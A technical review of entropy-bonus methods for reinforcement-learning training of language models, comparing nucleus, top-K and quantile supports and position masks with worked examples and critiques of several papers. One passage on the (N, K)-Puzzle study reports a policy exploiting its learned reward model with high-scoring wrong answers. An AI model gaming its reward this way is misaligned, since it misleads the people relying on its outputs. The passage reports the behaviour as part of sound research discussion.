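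AEnt keeps a fixed share of the vocabulary, the top $1-p$ by score, and discards the remaining $p$. In Shen's main experiments, $p$ was 0.33 or 0.25.

The table shows how many of 150,000 tokens each rule keeps in three situations. A plain top-20 rule is included for comparison.

| Rule | One token has 0.999 | Three plausible tokens, 0.1% in the tail | All tokens equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
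| Top-20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| TRE-K, $K = 2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nucleus at 0.95 (SIREN's rule) | 1 | 3 | 142,500 |
| TRE-P, threshold 0.99 | 1 | 3 | 148,500 |
| AEnt, $p = 0.33$ | 100,500 | 100,500 | 100,500 |

The nucleus is the only rule here that adapts to the position. When the policy splits most of its probability among three words, the nucleus contains those three, while TRE-K leaves one out and top-20 adds 17 from the tail. But the nucleus grows to almost the whole vocabulary when the policy is uniform, which is when a restriction is needed most.

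### AEnt's two thirds of the vocabulary

A set of 100,500 tokens does not fit Shen's description of AEnt as smoothing the policy over a compact set of reasonable responses. Using this set lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. In the earlier example of a 1% leak, entropy rises by 0.162 nats instead of 0.166 if the policy leaks only into the part of the tail that AEnt keeps.

The paper defines the support as the "top (1−p) percent tokens", which Ant Group's code implements as a share of the vocabulary. The code multiplies the vocabulary size by $p$, rounds down and masks that number of the lowest-scoring tokens. The example configuration sets $p$ to 0.3, which keeps 105,000 of 150,000 tokens. The definition could conceivably mean the most likely tokens that together hold a $1-p$ share of the probability, but that would be a narrow nucleus and a very different method.

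In a trained model, the lowest-scoring third of the vocabulary has almost no probability, so removing it should hardly change the bonus or its gradient. AEnt with $p$ at 0.33 is in effect a full-vocabulary bonus with an adjustable coefficient.

Shen's synthetic test used a much stricter setting. It discarded 98% of the 100,000 actions when 10 or 15 were optimal, 98.5% when 5 were, and 99.7% when only one was, leaving between 300 and 2,000 actions. Clamping helped in this test where the standard bonus did not, but the result is not evidence that discarding only a third of the actions would help. On a vocabulary of 150,000, even the 98% setting would keep 3,000 tokens, far more than the few that are plausible at a typical position.

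The language-model experiments are therefore weak evidence for restricting the support. AEnt scored higher on average than the full-vocabulary bonus, but the clamp is unlikely to be the reason. The adaptive coefficient could explain the difference instead, although a constant coefficient reached similar scores in Shen's comparison. Shen reports that AEnt beat the baselines at several values of $p$ and advises raising $p$ until performance drops. He also says that the paper does not analyze the clamped entropy theoretically, and that a better choice of support could bring significant gains. A direct test would repeat the language-model runs with 99.9% or more of the vocabulary removed.

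### Top-20 entropy as a measurement and as an objective

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, used entropy in a different kind of training, where models learn to imitate example texts. To avoid overwriting what the models already knew, they multiplied the loss on each token by the model's entropy at that position, so that examples contradicting a confident prediction had little influence. To save memory, they computed the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens and divided it by $\ln 20$. This top-20 entropy had a correlation of 0.999 with the full entropy and took less than 0.4 kilobytes of extra memory. They concluded that the tail contributes negligibly, which at first seems to suggest that the choice of support hardly matters.

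That conclusion is sound for their purpose, because they used entropy as a weight. They needed to know which positions were uncertain, and the top 20 tokens are enough to tell. An entropy bonus, however, changes the distribution in whichever direction raises entropy fastest, and that direction can differ between the two entropies even when their values agree closely on existing distributions.

The chain rule from the previous section makes this precise. Suppose that every position leaks the same share $q$ of its probability, spread over the tail in the same way, and that the top 20 tokens make up the head. Then

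$$H = \underbrace{h(q) + q\,H_{\text{tail}}}_{\text{the same everywhere}} + (1-q)\,H_{\text{head}}.$$

The full entropy is a linear function of the rescaled head entropy, so their correlation is exactly 1 for any $q$, even with a 10% leak at every position, which would ruin any text of more than a few dozen tokens. A correlation of 0.999 therefore shows that the top 20 tokens account for the differences between positions, but not that the tail is harmless.

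Raising the scores of all the tail tokens together increases the full entropy but does not change the truncated entropy. As training continues, the full-vocabulary bonus moves the policy towards distributions on which the two measures differ. For a uniform policy, for example, the full entropy is 11.9 nats and the top-20 entropy is 3.0 nats.

Truncated entropy is insensitive to leakage by design, so it can look normal in the logs while the tail grows. It is safer to train on truncated entropy and log it alongside either the full entropy or the tail's total probability.

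### Positions where the policy is already confident

When one token has a probability of 0.999, a nucleus at 0.95 or 0.99 contains only that token, so the bonus and its gradient are zero. Huang and colleagues present this as an advantage because it switches the bonus off where the model is highly confident, and it is the right behaviour after a prompt like "2 + 2 =".

It also means that a nucleus bonus can slow a position's collapse onto a wrong token while several tokens are still in the nucleus, but cannot reverse the collapse once only one remains. With a 0.95 nucleus, a top token with probability 0.951 is alone in the support, and the truncated entropy is zero. If its probability falls to 0.949 and the second token has 0.04, the support has two tokens and the entropy is 0.17 nats. Because training treats the support as fixed, the bonus has zero gradient at 0.951 and does not push the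 policy toward this higher entropy.

At a position with entropy $H$, the most likely token has a probability of at least $e^{-H}$, so an entropy below 0.01 means that token's probability is above 0.99. More than half the tokens in Wang and colleagues' sample had an entropy below 0.01. At all of those positions, the nucleus contains only the most likely token and the bonus is inactive. A nucleus rule therefore restricts the bonus by position as well as by token.

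A top-20 rule always keeps 20 tokens, so the bonus stays on even when the model is nearly certain. Suppose the favourite has probability 0.999, the next 19 tokens share 0.0009 and the tail, which is the rest of the vocabulary, has 0.0001. The bonus pulls the favourite's score down by 0.009, compared with 0.23 in the three-token example, so any revival of the alternatives would start slowly. If the position has one right answer, all 19 alternatives are mistakes. With no reward to oppose it, and with independent scores, the bonus would eventually give each of the 20 tokens just under 5%. The tail would grow from 0.01% to about 6%, because the favourite's score would fall so far.

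TRE-K pulls probability towards a single runner-up, and its scaling factor makes the pull much stronger. If one token is right and has all the probability, moving 1% of it evenly across the vocabulary raises the full-vocabulary entropy by 0.175 nats. Moving 1% to the runner-up raises TRE-K's truncated entropy by 0.056 nats, which becomes 0.96 after scaling by 17.2. Huang and colleagues used the same coefficient, 0.001, for both bonuses, so at positions with only one right token, TRE-K rewards a 1% chance of error over five times as much as the bonus it was meant to improve on. The runner-up is usually a less damaging mistake than a random token.

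This may explain an instability that Huang and colleagues saw on Countdown, the arithmetic task. During training, the average probability of the most likely token rose to about 0.99 under plain PPO but fell to about 0.67 midway through under TRE-K. Under TRE-P it fluctuated early on and then settled at about 0.9. They attribute the drop under TRE-K to using a fixed number of tokens even when the distribution is sharply peaked. The scaling factor would make that problem worse, although they did not run TRE-K without it.

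They also tested the limiting case $K = 1$. The truncated entropy of one token is always zero, so they substituted the min-entropy, $-\ln(\max_a \pi_a)$, which rewards the policy for lowering the probability of its most likely token. It did worse than plain PPO on all three tasks. The derivative of the min-entropy with respect to any other token's score is that token's probability, so the bonus raises the score of every other token, including those in the tail. This makes it closer to an entropy sum without rescaling than to a truncated entropy.

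### A support that changes with the policy

SIREN, TRE and AEnt all choose the support from the current policy, so training changes the support as well as the probabilities inside it. For a nucleus, this can create a feedback loop. In the three-token example with 1% in the tail, the three plausible tokens just reach a threshold of 0.99. If the bonus makes them equally likely, the tail grows to 1.27% and they no longer reach the threshold, so the nucleus must extend into the tail. If the tail is spread evenly, the nucleus takes in about 32,000 more tokens, and the bonus starts to raise their probabilities too.

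The tails of real token distributions fall off steeply, so the nucleus would grow by far fewer tokens, and the reward would oppose the change. TRE-P also partly limits the effect, because its scaling factor shrinks as the support grows, from 10.8 for three tokens to about 1.15 for 32,000. Still, a flatter policy has a larger nucleus, which allows the bonus to flatten the policy further. Once the policy is nearly uniform, the nucleus includes almost the whole vocabulary and no longer restricts the bonus.

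A lower threshold lets the tail hold more probability before the loop begins. With a nucleus at 0.95, the bonus does not raise the tail's probability until it exceeds 5%. But a 5% chance of sampling a tail token at each step would already ruin a long answer, and below that level only the reward pushes the tail's probability down.

Results from Jiang and colleagues confirm that restricting the bonus is not enough to control entropy. SIREN normally includes a term that holds entropy near its initial level. When they removed that term but kept the nucleus and the restriction to high-entropy positions, entropy still rose too far, even with a coefficient of 0.0001. SIREN averages the bonus over the selected positions only, which makes it stronger at each of them. But if it selected one position in five, the bonus at each would still be only half as strong as a full-vocabulary bonus with a coefficient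 of 0.001, and that bonus caused no entropy explosion in their other runs. The result is consistent with a growing nucleus, but they do not report the size of the nucleus during training. Entropy could also have risen because the plausible tokens became closer in probability.

Fixed-size supports avoid this loop. A top-20 set always has 20 tokens, and the bonus tends to keep the same ones because it raises the scores of the weakest tokens in the set and doesn't directly change the scores of tokens outside it. A new token enters only if the reward, or a side effect of the shared weights, lifts it above the twentieth token. But the bonus spreads probability across all 20 tokens, whether or not they make sense.

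Another option is to use a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning to choose which tokens count as likely. The set eligible for the bonus would then not grow if training accidentally made other tokens more likely or flattened the policy's distribution. Even after an entropy explosion, the set would still contain the tokens that were originally plausible.

A frozen support has its own drawbacks. The program must run the frozen model over every sampled response, which recipes without a reference model avoid. The frozen model may also predict poorly on text that it would not have written, and its nucleus could exclude a useful step that the policy has since learned. If the policy gave such a step 99% of its probability, the bonus would even out the remaining 1% among the tokens in the nucleus, at full strength because of the rescaling, but would not affect the choice between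 the new step and those tokens. On balance, a frozen support looks safer against entropy explosion but less useful late in a long run. Shen, Jiang and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues did not test one.

An earlier method did use a frozen nucleus, but to penalise responses rather than to compute a bonus. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, trained a small model of 124 million parameters to combine $N$ numbers into an expression that equals $K$. The rewards came from a learned reward model, and the policy soon learned to produce wrong answers that the reward model scored highly. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model was either strong enough to stop learning or too weak to help. The researchers therefore replaced the reward for a whole response with −40 if any of its tokens fell outside the 0.95 nucleus of the frozen starting model.

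This rule actively pushes the tail down, which a truncated bonus cannot do. It also helped alongside their entropy bonus, whose coefficient of 0.04 was far above the values that destabilised later reasoning models. Without the rule or the drift penalty, accuracy quickly fell to zero. In the main run with the learned reward model, accuracy rose for about 2,500 steps and then dropped below its starting level, because the policy could exploit the reward model without leaving the nucleus.

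The penalty suits short answers, such as the puzzle's typical solution of three small equations, because a good response has a fair chance of staying inside the nucleus at every token. If each token had even a 0.1% chance of falling outside the nucleus, the rule would penalize most 1,000-token responses, including many correct ones. For long reasoning, the rule would need to use a wider nucleus or penalize individual tokens instead of the whole response.

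## Applying the bonus only at decision points in the reasoning

A bonus computed over likely tokens can still do harm where only one of them is right. After "2 + 2 =", a top-20 rule rewards the policy for giving probability to 19 wrong tokens. Leaving out such positions concentrates the bonus where more than one token could be right. But decision points aren't labeled during training, so a program has to find them, and most methods use the policy's own entropy to identify them.

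### The 80/20 experiment

The main evidence for this approach, from Wang and colleagues, is indirect because they restricted the reward-driven update and used no entropy bonus.

The lists of high-entropy words come from averaging the entropy over all occurrences of each token, excluding tokens that appeared 100 times or fewer. The training experiment used the DAPO recipe. The table compares updating only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy with updating all of them. Scores are mean accuracy over 16 samples, and lengths are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

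| Starting model | Tokens updated | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B base | All | 55.8% | 45.6% | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B base | Top 20% | 63.5% | 56.7% | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B base | All | 45.2% | 38.1% | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B base | Top 20% | 50.4% | 42.9% | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B base | All | 33.3% | 25.4% | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B base | Top 20% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 5,508 |

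On the 8B model, updating only the other 80% of tokens lowered accuracy substantially. On the two larger models, updating the top 10% did slightly worse than updating the top 20%, and updating all tokens did clearly worse.

Part of this result follows from the softmax. The gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to the scores has an expected squared size of $1 - \sum_a \pi_a^2$. This is 0.02 where one token has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, but 0.70 at the proof step where "So", "But", "Suppose" and "Wait" have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The uncertain position therefore contributes 35 times as much. Half of all positions have an entropy below 0.01, and the value there is at most 0.02, so dropping them changes the update very little.

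This explains why training on a fifth of the tokens can be enough, but not why it worked better than training on all of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the low-entropy tokens hinder exploration, and they found that overall entropy stayed highest when they kept about 20% of tokens. Responses also grew longer, by 24% on the 32B model and 61% on the 14B model, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the gain.

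Other teams have not found the same benefit on smaller models. Jiang and colleagues applied the rule to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared it with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. On average across five benchmarks, the rule raised the accuracy of majority answers from 48.7% to 49.8% but lowered mean accuracy from 44.2% to 43.3%. In *Which Tokens Matter?*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested it on three sizes of Qwen2.5, using problems from AIME and the easier AMC competition. Mean accuracy fell from 12.15% to 11.64% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 18.53% to 17.86% at 3 billion, but rose from 29.05% to 29.88% at 7 billion.

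These results agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that the benefit grows with model size. They support the claim that a minority of tokens carries most of the reward signal. The stronger claim, that training improves when the other tokens get no update, depends mainly on the 14B and 32B runs, where the AIME gains are one to three problems out of 30.

Wang and colleagues also argue against a uniform entropy bonus, because it raises entropy at the majority of positions, where the model is confident. They prefer clip-higher, the raised upper clipping limit from DAPO, since the tokens whose probabilities change most in an update tend to be at positions where the model is uncertain. A bonus that skips the confident positions would answer their objection, and SIREN is an attempt to build one.

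### SIREN's peak-entropy mask

SIREN first computes the truncated entropy $H'_{i,t}$ of the nucleus at every position $t$ of response $i$. It then finds a cutoff for that response, the $\tau$-quantile $q_i$ of its entropies, and keeps the positions at or above the cutoff. The bonus uses the average over all kept positions in the batch:

$$m_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } H'_{i,t} \ge q_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \bar H = \frac{\sum_{i,t} m_{i,t}\,H'_{i,t}}{\sum_{i,t} m_{i,t}}.$$

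Jiang and colleagues state neither the quantile nor the nucleus threshold $p$. The example below assumes a quantile of 0.8, which keeps the top fifth of positions, and $p = 0.95$. It uses invented probabilities for the response "Suppose n is even. Then n = 2k", counted as ten tokens.

| Token written | Probabilities of the policy's options | Nucleus entropy | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | Yes |
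| n | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | No |
| is | 0.99, 0.01 | 0 | No |
| even | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.67 | No |
| . | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | No |
| Then | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| n | 0.96, with 0.04 spread over 1,000 tokens | 0 | No |
| = | 0.97, 0.03 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0 | No |
| k | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.37 | No |

The cutoff falls between 0.67 and 0.90, so the mask keeps "Suppose" and "Then", and $\bar H$ is 1.09 nats. Without the mask, the average over all ten positions would be 0.40.

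The choice of entropy measure changes the seventh token's rank. Its full-vocabulary entropy is 0.44 nats, nearly all of it from probability leaking into the tail, and would rank it fifth. Its nucleus entropy is zero, so SIREN does not treat it as a decision point.

The average covers only the kept positions, so each of the two has a weight of one half instead of one tenth, and the bonus is five times as strong there. Averaging over the whole batch also gives longer responses more weight, because a response of 3,000 tokens contributes three times as many kept positions as one of 1,000.

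Even so, restricting the positions would limit the damage from a leak. With a 1% leak at only 200 of 1,000 positions, a response would have a 13% chance of avoiding the tail, compared with 0.004% if every position leaked. A 13% chance is still far too low for useful training, so SIREN also restricts the tokens.

### Where the bonus pulls hardest

Choosing the positions with the highest entropy does not choose the ones where a bonus has most effect. For a position with two options, of probabilities $\pi$ and $1-\pi$, the bonus lowers the favourite's score by

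$$\pi(1-\pi)\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The pull of the entropy bonus is zero when two tokens are equally likely, because the entropy is already at its maximum. It is 0.10 at a 60–40 split and peaks at 0.22 when the more likely token has a probability of about 0.82, where the entropy is only 0.47 nats.

A two-way choice reaches Wang and colleagues' top-20% cutoff of 0.672 nats only if neither option has more than about 60%. A rule with that cutoff would exclude the position at 82 to 18, where a bonus would push the probabilities toward an even split more than twice as strongly as at 60 to 40. It would readily include positions with three or four weak options. Selecting high-entropy positions therefore protects choices where no option dominates yet, but does little for those where one is starting to.

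Whether this is a weakness depends on how much the choice matters. In the example, one option has 80% probability at the full stop, but it hardly matters whether the sentence ends there or continues after a comma. If the two options were different proof strategies, it would be worth applying the bonus before the probability of either one fell close to zero.

### When most positions are certain

The mask can also stop excluding positions as the policy becomes more confident. If the nucleus holds a single token at more than four-fifths of a response's positions, the entropy at those positions is zero, and so is the 0.8 quantile. Every position is then at or above the cutoff, so the mask keeps them all.

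If training made the policy certain of every token in the example except the first, all ten positions would pass, and the weight on "Suppose" would drop from one half to one tenth. The other nine positions would contribute no gradient but would still count in the average. The bonus would therefore weaken at the positions where the policy still had a choice as it became certain at the others.

With a quantile of 0.5, this problem would occur from the start on text like Wang and colleagues' sample, where just over half the tokens had entropy below 0.01. Keeping only positions with entropy above zero would fix it, but SIREN's published equations don't include that condition.

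Apart from such ties, the selected positions are likely to change slowly. Wang and colleagues had a trained Qwen3-14B write responses, then computed the entropy of each position under earlier checkpoints. The original model and the final one, 1,360 steps apart, shared 87% of the positions in their top 20% by entropy, compared with 20% expected by chance. That run had no entropy bonus, and adding one might move the positions more. Still, the overlap suggests that a frozen copy of the original model could choose both the positions and the likely tokens.

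### Weighting positions instead of discarding them

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *PAEC* that discarding supposedly unimportant positions may lose useful gradient from the entropy term. Their method, Position-Aware Entropy Calibration, gives each position a weight between 0 and 1 and scales the bonus by that weight. It also adds a penalty when the weighted average entropy falls too low.

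The weight depends on a score with two parts. The first part is the nucleus entropy divided by its maximum, $\ln|S_t|$, where $S_t$ is a nucleus at 0.85. The second measures how close the two leading tokens are. Yang and colleagues write it with a sigmoid of the gap between log-probabilities, which simplifies to twice the runner-up's share of the pair's combined probability:

$$s_t = \frac{H'_t}{\ln|S_t|} + 0.3\cdot\frac{2\,p^{(2)}_t}{p^{(1)}_t + p^{(2)}_t}, \qquad w_t = \sigma\big(12\,(s_t - \tau)\big).$$

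Here $p^{(1)}_t$ and $p^{(2)}_t$ are the two largest probabilities in the nucleus, and $\tau$ is the 0.8 quantile of the scores in the response. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A nucleus with only one token scores zero.

In the ten-token example, the weights are 0.74 for "Suppose", 0.71 for "even", 0.44 for "Then" and 0.03 for the full stop. The other six are about 0.000001. Dividing by the maximum ranks the near-even choice at "even" above the three-way choice at "Then", whereas SIREN drops the choice at "even". PAEC's score therefore corrects much of the bias towards positions with many options.

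The soft weights matter less. They restore some gradient to positions near the cutoff, such as "Then", but almost none to positions well below it. This answers the objection only in part, because a hard mask on the same score would have kept "Suppose" and "even" and lost only "Then" and the full stop. Yang and colleagues tested the method without any mask, but showing what the soft weights add would require a comparison with a hard mask on the same score.

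PAEC blocks the gradient through the scores and weights. Otherwise, training could raise the weighted average entropy by shifting weight towards positions that already had high entropy, without making the policy more uncertain at any position. SIREN doesn't need this block because its mask, like its nucleus, passes no gradient.

Ties probably affect PAEC as well. With a threshold at the 0.8 quantile and a steep sigmoid, the average weight should usually be near 0.2, as in the example, where it is 0.19. In training it rose from about 0.32 to 0.45, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the mask was neither a hard cutoff nor a uniform bonus. But if more than four-fifths of the positions in a response have a one-token nucleus, the threshold is zero and each of those positions gets a weight of exactly 0.5. A growing share of such responses would produce the observed rise. Because the entropy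 at those positions is zero, their weights increase the denominator but not the numerator, which weakens the bonus at positions where the model has a real choice.

### Letting each response set its own cutoff

A fixed quantile selects the same share of tokens from every response, regardless of how many have high entropy. Wu, George and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPINE* that this is brittle because the entropy profile varies between questions and changes during training. Their method derives a cutoff from the shape of each response's entropy distribution.

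SPINE sorts the token entropies of a response into a histogram of 100 bins and applies Otsu's criterion, a way of dividing values into two groups. For each possible split, it computes

$$\omega_0\,\omega_1\,(\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2,$$

where $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are the shares of tokens below and above the split and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their mean entropies. It uses the split with the largest value and selects the tokens above it. In the ten-token example, leaving aside the rounding into bins, the best split lies between 0.50 and 0.67 nats. SPINE would select "Suppose", "even" and "Then", one more than SIREN.

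This rule would also avoid the ties, because a response with one uncertain token and nine certain ones has an obvious split. But Otsu's criterion always splits the values into two groups, even when there is no clear gap between them, as is mostly the case for token entropies. SPINE also ranks positions by full-vocabulary entropy, so it can treat a position as a decision point when its entropy is high only because probability has leaked to many unlikely tokens.

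SPINE applies its reward-driven update only at the selected tokens, along with a penalty for drifting from the original model and a term that keeps entropy within a band. Wu and colleagues designed it for test-time training, where the model trains on questions without known answers and the majority answer among its own samples is treated as correct. Rewards based on that answer are often wrong, so it is more important to limit what an update can change. This reason for excluding the other tokens is weaker when a program checks the answers. One could then use SPINE's cutoff to choose which tokens receive an entropy bonus, while still applying the reward-driven update to all tokens.

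### Does high entropy mark a decision?

A policy's entropy can be high where the choice of token matters little and low where it matters a lot. If the policy spreads its probability across "So", "Thus" and "Therefore", its entropy is high, but the argument continues in much the same way whichever word it writes. A policy that gives a plus sign 97% and a minus sign 3% has an entropy of only 0.13 nats, although the sign may decide the answer.

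Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test. While a trained model solved AIME problems, they changed the sampling temperature separately for tokens with entropy above and below the 0.672 cutoff. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy much more at the high-entropy tokens than at the low-entropy ones. Raising it worked much better at the high-entropy tokens than at the low-entropy ones, where it could produce nonsense.

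The second result is good evidence that confident positions tolerate little added randomness, which supports leaving them out of the bonus. The first result is weaker evidence because lowering the temperature barely changes the probabilities at a confident position. Halving the temperature raises a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.9999, but raises that of the most likely token in the four-way choice from 0.40 to 0.53. The test also changed thousands of positions at once, so it shows that variety at uncertain positions is useful overall, but not how many of those positions are real decisions.

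Word lists give some further support. PAEC gave high weights to "Therefore", "Since", "Let" and "implies" in a sample response. Jiang and colleagues collected the tokens that SIREN selected in 16 responses to each of eight problems from MATH. Frequent ones included "Given", "To" and "Consider", which often open a step, but also "The", "sum" and "value". They conclude that the mask captures the key information in a solution. But the list doesn't show how often the mask left out the same words, and common words appear often in almost any selection.

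A stricter test would be to take one position, force each plausible token in turn, and let the policy finish the response many times from each. The position would be a decision point if the tokens led to different methods or success rates, whereas the same mix of outcomes would mean that its entropy reflected only wording. This would take a lot of compute, since each position needs dozens of full responses, but a few hundred positions would be enough to estimate how often high entropy marks a real choice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that PAEC's score is a proxy that doesn't measure causal influence, and suggest interventions of this kind as future work.

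### The token that the policy wrote

Entropy describes the options at a position but not which of them the policy chose. Lv and colleagues argue that this omission matters for learning. An unlikely token at an uncertain position may be a useful new idea, while an unlikely token at a confident position is more often an accident. They combine the two quantities in the Relative Surprisal Index,

$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\ln \pi(o_t)}{H_t},$$

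where $o_t$ is the token that the policy wrote. The index is zero when the token is as surprising as the average draw from that distribution, positive when it is less surprising and negative when it is more so.

Lv and colleagues apply the reward-driven update only to tokens whose index falls within an interval, which was −6 to 0.9 for their 3B model. At the four-way proof step, "So" has an index of 0.28 and "Wait" has −0.80, so the rule keeps both. After "2 + 2 =", it drops the wrong answer with a probability of 0.01, whose index is −81. It keeps "4", whose index is 0.82, even though the entropy there is low, so the rule is very different from a high-entropy filter. If a position has only two options, the upper limit excludes the more likely one only when its probability exceeds about 0.9999.

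The method raised mean accuracy over GRPO by 2.1 points at 1.5B, 3.3 at 3B and 2.2 at 7B, and beat the top-20% entropy rule at every size. For those gains, Lv and colleagues tried three upper limits and used the best one for each model, which was different each time. With the limit at 0.9 for all three models, the gains were 0.5, 3.3 and 0.1 points. All the runs used the same random seed, so the smaller differences may be noise.

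They also compared the distributions before and after reinforcement learning to find the positions that changed most. Their index picked out more of these positions than entropy did. But a position can change a great deal without being a decision point, for example if the model learns a new way to format its answer.

The objection is strong for the reward-driven update, which raises or lowers the probability of the token the policy sampled. It is much weaker for an entropy bonus, because the bonus's gradient at a position depends on the whole distribution, not on which token was sampled. At the proof step, for example, the bonus has the same immediate effect whether the policy sampled "So" or "Wait".

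A token sampled by accident can still lead the policy into confused text, where many positions have high entropy because no continuation makes sense. A peak-entropy mask would select those positions and reward the policy for staying uncertain there. One possible safeguard, suggested by Lv and colleagues' lower limit, is to withhold the bonus at positions just after a very surprising token, but none of the methods above does this.

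### Equal entropy, different distributions

In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) object that different distributions can have the same entropy. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does a distribution in which one token has 95% of the probability and the other 5% is spread evenly over about 20,000 tokens. A bonus would be useful in the first case if the two tokens lead to different arguments, but in the second it would mostly shift probability to the unlikely tokens.

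Nucleus entropy separates this pair: with a nucleus threshold of 0.95, it is 0.69 nats for the even choice and zero for the leak. The objection therefore applies more to Wang and colleagues' rule and SPINE, which rank by full entropy, than to SIREN and PAEC. Second-order Rényi entropy, $H_2 = -\ln\sum_a \pi_a^2$, which Feng and colleagues prefer, also separates them. Squaring the probabilities makes the tail almost irrelevant, so $H_2$ is 0.69 for the even choice and 0.10 for the leak.

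None of these measures can distinguish a choice between two synonyms from a choice between two methods if the probabilities are the same. That requires information about what the tokens mean or what follows them.

Feng and colleagues apply the reward-driven update only to the 10% of positions where the next-token distribution differs most from the average over the response. They measure this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to $\ln 2$. On Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they report an average improvement in pass@4 of 4.58% over baselines that included GRPO and the top-20% entropy rule.

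Taken literally, however, this definition does not single out uncertain positions. If the policy is certain of the word "hexagon" in a response that rarely uses it, the distribution at that position is almost completely different from the average, so the divergence is close to its maximum. A choice between "So", "But" and "Then", which recur throughout the response, scores lower because it overlaps more with the average. The score may still help identify tokens that are useful to reinforce, but it would be a poor guide for an entropy bonus, because the bonus would push the policy away from "hexagon" where no other word is right.

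## Targets, bands and adaptive coefficients for the restricted bonus

Among the tokens it covers, a restricted bonus still pushes the policy towards equal probabilities, such as one third each for a nucleus of three tokens or 5% each under a top-20 rule. If they became equal, the text might stay readable, but the policy would no longer give the better continuation a higher probability.

The reward counteracts this push only in proportion to how much the choice of token changes the chance of a correct answer. Suppose a position has two plausible tokens, and let $Q_a$ be the chance of a correct answer after token $a$. The probabilities that maximise expected reward plus $\beta$ times entropy are proportional to $e^{Q_a/\beta}$, a result that Shen uses in proving his bound. If $\beta$ is 0.005 and the two chances differ by 0.01, the policy settles at 88% for the better token and 12% for the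 worse one. Over 200 such choices, expected reward would fall by about 0.24 if the losses simply added up. On a question that the policy never solves, both chances are zero, so the split drifts to 50–50.

A constant coefficient therefore also needs a rule for how much entropy is enough. SIREN uses a target, AEnt uses a band with an adjustable coefficient, and SPINE uses a band that moves with the policy.

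### SIREN's anchor

At the first training step, SIREN computes $\bar H$, the nucleus entropy averaged over the selected positions, and stores it as the anchor $H_a$. From then on it penalises the squared distance from that value instead of rewarding entropy:

$$J' = J_{\mathrm{PO}} - \beta\,(\bar H - H_a)^2.$$

The gradient of the second term is $2\beta\,(H_a - \bar H)\,\nabla \bar H$, so SIREN behaves like an ordinary bonus with a coefficient of $2\beta(H_a - \bar H)$, which shrinks as entropy approaches the anchor and turns negative above it. The table lists this coefficient for an anchor of 1.0 and a $\beta$ of 0.005, the value Jiang and colleagues used in their main runs.

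| Measured entropy | Squared distance | Penalty | Equivalent bonus coefficient | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.0008 | +0.004 | Raises entropy |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.00125 | −0.005 | Lowers entropy |

Entropy will usually settle below the anchor, because the push is zero at the anchor itself and the reward-driven update tends to keep pulling entropy down. Suppose a constant coefficient of 0.002 would just offset that pull. SIREN's push is equally strong when entropy is 0.2 below the anchor, so entropy would settle near 0.8. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the gap would have to be 1.0, which means an entropy of zero.

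This fits what Jiang and colleagues observed. At 0.001, SIREN had little or no control over entropy, and the policy converged early. At 0.005, entropy stayed substantial early on, rose slightly between steps 50 and 80, and then declined gradually to a level above the other runs in the comparison. They describe the decline as healthy convergence after exploration, but it could equally be the gap that this kind of controller leaves.

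Engineers call a push proportional to the error proportional control, and the usual cure for the gap is to add a second push proportional to the sum of past errors. *EntroPIC* (2025) applies both to language-model training, although it reweights the reward-driven update according to the sign of the advantage and adds no entropy bonus. With $e_k$ for the measured entropy minus the target at step $k$, its control signal is

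$$\alpha = K_p\,e_k + K_i \sum_{t<k} e_t,$$

where $K_p$ and $K_i$ are fixed gains. The sum keeps growing while entropy is off target, so the controller can go on pushing after the current error has disappeared. SIREN has no such term.

### AEnt's band and adjustable coefficient

AEnt leaves the bonus in its ordinary form and changes the coefficient $\lambda$ after each training step. Shen sets a lower and an upper limit for the clamped entropy $\tilde H$ and applies the rule

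$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{[\lambda_{\text{low}},\,\lambda_{\text{high}}]}\Big[\lambda + \eta\max(0,\tilde H_{\text{low}} - \tilde H) - \eta\max(0,\tilde H - \tilde H_{\text{high}})\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, and the projection moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest end. (Shen writes the rule with minima and calls the step size $\beta$.) While entropy is inside the band, the coefficient does not change.

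For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH, the entropy band was 0.15 to 0.24, the step size was 0.002, and the coefficient started at 0.002 and could range from 0.0006 to 0.009. An entropy of 0.10 is 0.05 below the band, so one update raises the coefficient by 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, to 0.0021. An entropy of 0.34 is 0.10 above the band, so one update lowers the coefficient from 0.002 to 0.0018. If entropy stayed at 0.34, the coefficient would reach its minimum after seven updates.

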